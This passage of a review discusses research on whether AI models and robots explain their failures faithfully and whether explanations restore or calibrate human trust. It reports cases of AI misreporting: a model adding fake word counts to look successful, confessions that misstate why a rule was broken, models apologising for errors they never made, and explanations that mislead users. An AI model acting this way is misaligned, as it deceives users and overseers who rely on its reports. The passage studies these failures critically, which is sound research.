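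Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than explanations of the same answers from models in other families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. They attribute this advantage to *privileged access*, meaning information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. A simpler explanation may be that the same habits produce both a model's explanations and its later answers, while other models have different habits.

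Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour and, separately, the other model's. Both learned from the same data about each model. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result and calls the overall evidence on models' privileged access to themselves mixed.

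### Can a model observe its own workings?

The most direct tests alter a model's internal activity and check whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such tests on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern that represents a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it was about to discuss that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

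With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. It gave its answer before the concept had appeared in its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from what it had written.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains a mistake. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model normally said that it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activity as it read the sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word and made up a reason why. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect.

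The model therefore seems to have checked a record of its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own. But its explanation was still false, because an experimenter had written the word and planted the concept. A model can evidently have some access to its internal states and still confabulate about causes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the first experiment shows self-observation. In Lindsey's trials, a model's activity was unusual exactly when someone had tampered with it, so a model could have done just as well by detecting only that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no tampering. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even after being told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models this way, because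 outsiders cannot access their internal activity. If Claude also detects only that something is odd, the ability would be more useful for detecting errors than for explaining them, because it would not identify the cause.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process should count as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could infer their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models were no better at inferring their own temperature than that of other models.

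Instead of relying on the model's account, developers could use tools that read its internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used such tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The tools were used to investigate, for example, whether a model suspects that it is being tested without mentioning it. Nobody knows the true answer in those cases. Anthropic also said in the Sonnet 4.5 card, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools on behaviour whose causes they had tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effect of prompt edits no better with the tools than from the transcript alone. The outputs often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour,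 but one tool's output linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

### Training models to confess

If models often have the relevant information but leave it out, training might help. OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a *confession*, a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the model is rewarded separately for an honest confession and for the answer, so admitting a fault does not lower its reward for the answer.

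The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* gives an example in which a model had to write sentences with set numbers of words. Without counting the words, it added figures such as "(12)" to the sentences to make it look as if it had. In its confession, the model acknowledged that the counts were wrong. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it only 4.4% of the time. Its confessions became more accurate during training, even as its main answers became better at fooling a weak judge.

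A confession can correctly report that a rule was broken and still give a misleading account of why, as the one about word counts does. According to the passage that The Decoder quotes, the assistant "made an attempt but failed". But an honest attempt would not explain the false numbers, which were there to give the impression of success. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* adds that OpenAI regards the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and that confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it.

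A model can also get a low rate of hidden faults by confessing to everything. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) guards against this in its training data, which consist of 385 factual questions. Each question appears once with a right answer in the model's turn and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model learns to reply "yes" or "no", so a model that always confessed would be wrong half the time.

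Models vary widely in how readily they admit to faults. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each of four traits, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, when answering 7 or 8 of 40 relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have these traits. Two Qwen models admitted to each trait at most once. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, because language models can invent citations without being trained to.

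Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give causes as well. After training on the results of prompt edits, models became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including in tests with planted hints that they had not trained on. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. Weak observers predicted better with these explanations, but strong observers predicted worse, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

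### When the user claims there was a mistake

Models also sometimes explain or apologise for mistakes they have not made. In one exchange in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model correctly stated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and the user replied that this did not seem right. The model agreed with the user, repeated that the wall fell in 1989, and apologised for the supposed error. In another exchange, a model insisted that its answer was correct.

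A chatbot may go along with a claim that it made a mistake even when the supposed mistake is not in the conversation. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a user who began by telling a chatbot that it had given a wrong answer "the other day". The chatbot did not question this. It asked for the topic so that it could provide the right information, and stressed how important the user's trust was.

An engineer who asks a model "why did you get this wrong?" learns little if the model agrees that it was wrong. The engineer could test the model's explanations by asking the same question about answers known to be right. If the model explains these nonexistent errors in as much detail, its explanations of real errors deserve little weight.

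Even a convincing explanation of a real mistake is hard to assess. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six recent models tried to identify which text a teenager had written, then explained their reasoning after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most contrite explanations. It opened by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions and used the word "stereotype" or a variant in 68, for example to acknowledge that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

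The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its judgement. But DeepSeek V4's explanation could also be true, since relying on stereotypes would explain its low accuracy. To test this, researchers could remove the enthusiasm for sport from the text, as Karvonen and colleagues removed "max" and "min" from the script, and see whether the model still attributes it to a teenager.

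## Does a robot's explanation of its failure restore people's trust?

An explanation can affect people's trust in a robot whether or not it gives the real cause of a failure. Most experiments on trust repair rely on this. Researchers write the explanation in advance, make the robot fail, and measure people's trust before and after the robot explains itself. These experiments can show whether an explanation restores trust, but whether people should trust the robot again also depends on how likely it is to fail again.

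The shooting-game experiment by Kox and colleagues is one of the three studies that the SHREC team cited on trustworthiness.

### Four messages after a missed enemy

Kox and colleagues had 66 people, mostly students, travel through a virtual landscape to a base camp. In the scenario, the players had little ammunition and had to avoid enemies, and a virtual robot told them at three points whether it had detected any. The robot first warned of enemies and advised them to take shelter, which proved right. Later it reported no enemies and advised them to move on, but an enemy appeared, shouting, and each player had to shoot him to continue.

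Shortly afterwards, the robot told every player that its advice had been wrong. It also explained to some players that it had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon. It told others that it was really sorry, told a third group both, and told the rest neither. The robot then warned of enemies again.

Players rated their trust on a seven-point scale after the first piece of advice proved right, after the enemy appeared, and after the third piece of advice, before they knew whether it was right. The average fell from 5.06 to 4.01, then rose to 4.44. The table gives a p-value for the recovery in each group, which is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if trust had not changed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

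| What the robot added to its admission | Players | p-value for the recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14 | 0.199 |
| Explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | below 0.001 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial to restoring trust and that an explanation made it more effective, though trust recovered significantly only in the group that heard both. Regret alone narrowly missed statistical significance, and an explanation alone had no detectable effect.

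Even the result for explanation and regret together is uncertain, because the groups differed before they heard any message. The players who would later hear both had lost more trust when the enemy appeared than those who would hear only one. Kox and colleagues had assigned players at random and treated them all the same up to that point, so the difference was presumably luck. A group that happens to give unusually low ratings will tend to give higher ones next time, whatever the robot says. At the end, the group that heard neither explanation nor regret trusted the robot more than the group that heard both, though no two groups differed significantly. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it does not show that the messages were useless.

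Players also rated how likely they were to follow each piece of advice. Their average rating fell from 6.09 for the second piece to 4.43 for the third, and neither the explanation nor the regret made a significant difference. (The paper describes a six-point scale, which cannot produce an average of 6.09, so one of the two must be misreported.)

It is unclear whether players should have regained their trust. The explanation describes a weakness that the robot still had, since any other enemy with an ally's weapon could cause the same mistake. A player who believed the explanation had good reason to doubt the robot the next time it reported no enemies. Players had much less reason to doubt the third piece of advice, which was a warning, because a robot that misses some enemies can still be right when it reports one. A general trust score doesn't separate trust in the robot's warnings from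 trust in its reports of no enemies.

After the game, some players said the explanation had reassured them. Others said it had made them uneasy, because they learned the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. The second reaction seems at least as reasonable as the first.

### A small average effect

The second study that the SHREC team cited is Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. It compares repair strategies with offering no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the overall effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

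A small effect can still be statistically significant, because significance depends partly on how many people take part. By a common convention, a "small" effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If a repair message had an effect of this size, a random person who heard it would have about a 56% chance of scoring higher on trust than a random person who did not. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

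A small effect would also help explain why individual experiments disagree. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. A simple comparison between two groups of 16 people would detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation less than one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. The few small experiments that do find such an effect will tend to overestimate it.

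The effect may still be larger than average in some situations. An apology for a rare accident and an excuse for a permanent defect might have very different results, and combining them in a meta-analysis would give an estimate somewhere in between.

### Explanations without a failure

The third study the SHREC team cited, *Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions* (Javaid and Estivill-Castro, 2021), is about building trust rather than repairing it. Its 63 participants played dominoes in groups of three with NAO, a small humanoid robot, which partnered one person against the other two. Five groups played three matches without explanations. The other 16 groups played two matches, and between the matches the robot explained some of its moves. It might say that it had played a double to block an opponent who had no tiles of a certain suit. In 11 of these groups,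 it also gave general facts and tips about the game.

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after playing. Trust after playing differed significantly between the conditions, and Javaid and Estivill-Castro conclude that explanations increased it. This is evidence that people trust a robot more when it gives reasons for ordinary decisions. It is only weak evidence about failures, because the robot was explaining its strategy, not necessarily a mistake.

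Two-thirds of the participants were also the robot's opponents. They could judge whether it seemed competent or honest, but they did not depend on its moves to win. Their ratings are therefore weaker evidence about trust between teammates, which the study was about.

The robot chose its moves with a method that approximates perfect play, so greater trust in its decisions may have been justified. But participants who heard explanations of both moves and general tips did not significantly change their opinion of whether the robot's strategy was correct and had helped them. The explanations may have made the robot seem more open or more pleasant to play with, without convincing people that it played well.

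### Errors and deliberate choices

A robot can also harm someone by doing what its designers intended. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that research on trust in robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to help another. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*.

In one experiment, 44 students searched for enemy troops in a virtual area that contained hidden explosives. A partner with a sensor led the way. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. It avoided one explosive, but later another went off a few metres ahead. The partner then explained either that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak, or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each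 student went on two missions and heard a different explanation on each.

The students rated three parts of their partner's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. *Ability* is whether the partner is competent, *benevolence* is whether it acts in the student's interest, and *integrity* is whether it follows acceptable principles, such as honesty.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
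| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner always gave an explanation, so some of the recovery in trust may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. Comparing the two explanations gives better evidence of their effect, because the same students heard both after similar explosions. Their ratings of the partner's benevolence returned to the original level when it blamed its sensor, but fell further when it said it had been saving time. Students judged the human and robot partners about equally.

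The fall in perceived benevolence was appropriate, because a student who finds out that the partner puts speed before their safety has learned something important about how it will behave on the next mission. Kox and colleagues similarly say that the aim is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

The ratings of ability are harder to justify. Students rated the partner's ability higher after learning that its sensor had been too weak to detect an explosive. But such a sensor will probably miss others, and the partner did not say that anyone had repaired it. Some students distinguished between the partner and its equipment. One wrote that the human partner had trusted his device and based his decisions on its readings. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but the student following behind is in just as much danger whether the partner or the sensor is at fault.

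The explanation about time, by contrast, suggests that the sensor may have worked and that the partner could have chosen a safer route. If so, students had reason to regain most of their confidence in the partner's ability. They regained only a little, ending with about as much confidence as after the explanation about the sensor.

Given these results, a robot that took a deliberate risk would seem more trustworthy if it blamed its sensor. Designers who want their robot to score well on trust therefore have an incentive to make it do so, but users would lose the information they most needed. It is unclear how this affects reliance, since the students were told to stay close to their partner and could not choose another route.

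### When more trust means fewer points

In an experiment with a delivery robot, people could decide for themselves whether to rely on it. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked people to imagine working in a hospital, where they had to sort medicines and get them to patients. For each of 60 deliveries, a participant could send a robot on its own or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded on its own 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave one of four kinds of message:

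- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its camera had confused it, but a member of staff had cleaned the lens and this wouldn't happen again
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as that the robot had received the wrong room information

The researchers analysed the choices with a *hidden Markov model*. They assumed that a person is always in one of two states, high or low trust, which nobody can observe directly. They used the choices to estimate how likely each event was to move a person from one state to the other.

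| After the robot | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Fails and denies responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Fails and gives a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Fails and gives a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Fails, apologises and promises | 67% | 4% |

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations are best at repairing trust and denials are best at preserving it, but the evidence for this ranking is limited. The analysis included only 16 people. Even if participants had sent the robot out alone every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per kind of message. Splitting these failures by high and low trust leaves about 30 for each percentage in the table, and probably fewer, so the difference between 10% and 4% could be only two or three choices. Every failure also came with a message, so the table can't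 be used to judge whether any message was better than silence.

The scoring system does make it possible to work out whether people should have trusted the robot. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. The average result of sending the robot alone was therefore:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Steering the robot earned people an average of 17.5 points more than sending it alone. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for the two options to be equally good. When people's trust was high, they sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and earned an average of 12.5 points, but when it was low, they did so about half the time and earned about 21. Messages that kept trust high therefore tended to lower people's scores.

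People may have had other reasons to send the robot alone. Steering took effort, and each participant received $12 for taking part. But the researchers had told them to get as many points as possible, and they trusted the robot too much to do that, even in the model's "low trust" state.

The long explanation was also misleading. According to it, staff had removed the cause of the failure or were working on it, but the robot's success rate stayed at 75% throughout. If cleaning a real robot's camera made the robot fail less often, the same explanation would give people a good reason to trust it again. To test whether an explanation repairs trust appropriately, an experiment needs at least two robots that give the same explanation after a failure, one that has improved and one that has not. It could then measure whether users can tell the two apart.

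When a robot denies fault because it was given the wrong room number, saying so can help users, because they can correct the number. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against using denial to shift blame when the robot is at fault, but people in their experiment had little means of checking who was right.

### Making up for the failure

A robot may be able to work around a failure as well as explain it. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) studied household robots that change their plan when they cannot carry out a request. In one of the study's stories, a user asks a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot to keep it clear, so the robot puts the groceries on the table.

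Online participants, 162 in all, each read one of six such stories in four versions. In the first, the robot neither found an alternative nor explained anything. In the other three it found an alternative and gave an explanation, which varied in content:

| Version | Alternative action | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | What kind of conflict had arisen |
| 3 | Yes | The reason for the conflict |
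| 4 | Yes | The reason for the conflict and for the robot's choice of alternative |

Participants trusted the robot more when it found an alternative and explained itself. But the first version did neither, so comparing it with the others cannot show how much the explanation contributed. People may prefer a robot that puts the groceries somewhere sensible, whether or not it explains why. A version that found an alternative without explaining itself would have separated the two effects. The increase in trust seems reasonable either way, since a robot that can work around a wet counter is more useful than one that stops.

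The participants' comments showed that this approach has limits, because what they wanted the robot to do depended on safety, privacy and complexity. A second study, in which 24 people interacted with a physical robot, suggested that both the alternative action and the explanation should depend on the kind of risk and how serious it is. For example, someone who doesn't mind the robot leaving groceries on the table might want it to ask before moving medicines or opening private letters.

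*Trust repair* experiments usually compare verbal responses, but *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) tested an offer of compensation alongside apology, denial, explanation and silence. People worked online with a robot that repeatedly either performed badly or behaved immorally. Compensation worked best, increasing people's trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort.

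Compensation, unlike an explanation, can make an unreliable robot worth using. If a failed delivery costs a user £10 and the robot's owner refunds £8, each failure costs the user only £2, so the user can sensibly use the robot more often without believing that it will fail less. Some of what looks like restored trust may therefore be an expectation of being paid back. That expectation would be misplaced where nobody can compensate for the loss, as when a patient receives the wrong medicine.

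### Repeated failures

An explanation may be less convincing after a robot's third failure than after its first. In an experiment whose abstract appears on the research website CPS-VO, a robot failed people three times and tried to repair their trust. How well its repair strategies worked depended partly on people's attitudes, and the influence of attitude changed from one failure to the next. The strategies were most effective relative to attitude after the second failure, and attitude mattered most for promises.

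Promises can lose credibility when a robot fails repeatedly, because each new failure can prove the last promise false. A person who hears "it won't happen again" after the first failure has little evidence either way. By the third failure, that person has seen two promises broken and has reason to doubt another. Specific explanations can lose credibility in the same way. A smudged camera may be bad luck the first time, but a robot that reports a different faulty part every week is probably unreliable.

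The model of the delivery robot does not allow for this, because it gives each kind of message the same chance of working every time. By its estimates, if a robot fails three times, denies each failure, and makes only successful deliveries in between, a person who started with high trust has a 68% chance of still having it. With apologies and promises, the chance is 30%. Those figures could be much too high for a robot that people come to know, because every delivery in the experiment involved a robot with a different name, so participants never saw a robot break its own promise.

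### Success without a message

A robot can also give people a reason to trust it again by succeeding. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* with 326 people, who watched videos online of a robot arm that had to put a disposable water bottle into a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score for *perceived reliability*. For example, a confidence of 4 gave a score of 4 for a bet on the robot and −4 for a bet on the coin.

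In the first video, some participants saw the robot fail, some saw it fail and then succeed, and some saw it succeed straight away. The failures had different effects on the score:

| What the robot did | Average change in perceived reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
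| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that the kind of failure matters is weak, because the result narrowly missed the standard that Violette and colleagues had set in advance. Success had a much clearer effect. When the robot succeeded later in the same video, the score rose by an average of 1.12 among all viewers, including those who had seen no failure. There was no significant difference between people who had seen a failure first and those who had not.

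Everyone then watched two more videos, in which the robot succeeded. Afterwards, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The average score in every condition was higher than before the first video, although the robot had never apologised or explained anything. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others.

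This pattern is fairly sensible. People in the first group had seen the robot succeed in two of three videos, which is reason enough to prefer it to a coin toss. The others had seen it complete the task in all three, and they were more confident. However, three videos are not much evidence for scores this close to the maximum of 5, and the last choice was hypothetical, so overconfidence had no consequences.

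In the shooting game, players gave their final trust rating after hearing the robot's message but before learning whether its third piece of advice was right, so they had no new evidence of its reliability. The delivery experiment allows a rough comparison of explanation with evidence. A single success was about twice as likely as a long explanation to turn low trust into high trust, though both estimates come from the same 16 people. Violette and colleagues did not give any group an explanation, so their experiment cannot show whether one would have sped up the recovery or closed the remaining gap.

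A series of successes is also of limited use for restoring trust when failures are rare or dangerous. A patient's family would not want to regain their trust in a medicine robot by watching it try again. An explanation could help more in these cases if it correctly described when the robot is likely to fail.

Explanations could also show people when to trust a robot less, as the video of the thermos suggests. The bottle was still on the table at the end, but 42% of the people who saw this video said that the robot had succeeded. Those who had bet on it then lost their $2, yet the group's average confidence in the robot did not fall. In a real kitchen, throwing away a good thermos would be worse than failing to pick up an empty bottle. If the robot had said that it mistook the thermos for the bottle, people would have had reason to trust it less around their belongings, but it would first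 have had to notice that the bottle was still there.

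## Do an assistant's explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People who read an assistant's answer may have only the explanation to judge it by, unlike people who have just watched a robot fail. The explanation helps them only if it leads them to accept more right answers without accepting as many additional wrong ones.

One way to measure this is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers that people accept from the percentage of right answers that they accept. Someone who accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has an *acceptance gap* of 50 points. Someone who accepts every answer has a gap of zero, and someone who decides by tossing a coin has a gap of zero on average. If explanations raise both percentages by the same number of points, the gap stays the same, and people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

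### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both percentages in a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers used only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

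For each question, participants saw one response from an assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity so that they could control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to three sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations, so half of Theta's answers were wrong. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct.

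The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions on which most people favour the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, but they report no significant difference between the two increases. Each percentage comes from 308 decisions, so the 4.6-point increase could itself be due to chance.

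The participants' ratings suggest that they could not tell good explanations from bad ones. When Theta's responses included no sources, participants rated how well they justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers also made people more confident in their final answers, and the share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

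Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. When shown without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. After a wrong answer, people ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time when they opened a link, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. The links may not account for all of that difference, because people who open them may be more careful in general. Even after opening a link, people still accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

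These sources were all real and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made Theta more credible, so false or irrelevant links might make people accept more wrong answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so some people were evidently reading closely. But they accepted about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than offset the increase in acceptance that explanations usually brought. The comparison also rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations,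 which may have differed from the others in other ways.

### What a rise in acceptance is worth

If explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, whether this matters depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and accepts 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both rates to 80%. The acceptance gap between right and wrong answers is zero with or without explanations.

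| | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions without explanations | 66 | 54 |
| Right decisions with explanations | 74 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted without explanations | 7 | 28 |
| Wrong answers accepted with explanations | 8 | 32 |

With the better assistant, explanations add eight right decisions, even though the user hasn't learned which answers to doubt. With the weaker assistant, they add two. If an assistant were right 50% of the time, explanations would add none, and if it were right less often, they would reduce the number of right decisions.

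When an assistant is very accurate, explanations can improve people's decisions merely by persuading them to accept its answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in many earlier studies where explanations improved people's performance, the AI was better at the task than the people were, so accepting its answers blindly would also have helped. In the studies they cite where people and AI were about equally good, explanations gave no improvement over the AI's prediction alone.

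The table also counts all mistakes as equally bad. With the weaker assistant, explanations lead the user to accept six more right answers and four more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations leave the user worse off. With the better assistant, the user accepts nine more right answers and one more wrong one, so the explanations leave the user worse off only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful. This may be the case for drug doses but is unlikely for film recommendations.

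The same reasoning applies to Kim and colleagues' comparison of sources alone with sources plus an explanation. Adding the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. If those increases were the same for assistants of any accuracy, people would make more right decisions with sources alone when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time, and more with the explanation added when it was right more often than that.

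### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Every explanation in that experiment was a paragraph arguing for the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve most of the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

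The researchers divided participants into five groups. One saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
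| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument did lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as in the two-sided group. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers, and they accepted fewer wrong ones.

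The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased *false trust*, which it defines as the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

On these figures, every kind of explanation helped, a more favourable result than Kim and colleagues'. However, each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them. Two groups would have to differ by about 14 points to rule out luck, but two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 7.3 points compared with no explanation. The experiment is also too small to show which kind of explanation is best.

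If the pattern held up, the choice between traces and two-sided arguments would depend on which mistakes matter most. Each group judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the trace group accepted more right answers and the two-sided group rejected more wrong ones. Two-sided arguments would therefore be preferable where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

Arguments against an answer may also make people doubt a solution they already know. When participants said they already knew the solution to a problem, they judged 80.0% of the answers correctly with no explanation but only 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Few participants claimed to know a solution, so this result needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with no explanation and 56.7% with two-sided arguments.

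Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and said it did for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had finished, so they could not have been reports of R1's reasoning. The traces may not have been faithful reports either. In a preliminary study of 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that many took ChatGPT's supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer.

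People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. But the rates Palod and colleagues report imply that 45% of the helpful traces led to wrong answers, compared with 56% of the unhelpful ones. People thus treated an unhelpful trace as much stronger evidence of a wrong answer than it was.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A wrong answer with an explanation can mislead people more than a wrong answer alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), received a verdict from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. To get reasons for wrong verdicts, the researchers gave GPT-3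 a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is FALSE because", or did the reverse with a false one.

| Effect on people's ratings | False headline labelled true | True headline labelled false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

A wrong verdict alone made participants' judgments considerably worse, and adding an explanation increased that harm by slightly less than half. Danry and colleagues call these explanations deceptive, but an assistant that was simply mistaken would produce the same kind of text.

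The paper's title comes from another comparison, in which explanations of wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than explanations of right ones. This difference may come more from people's initial ratings than from the explanations. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point if the AI confirms it, but down by three if the AI calls it false. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

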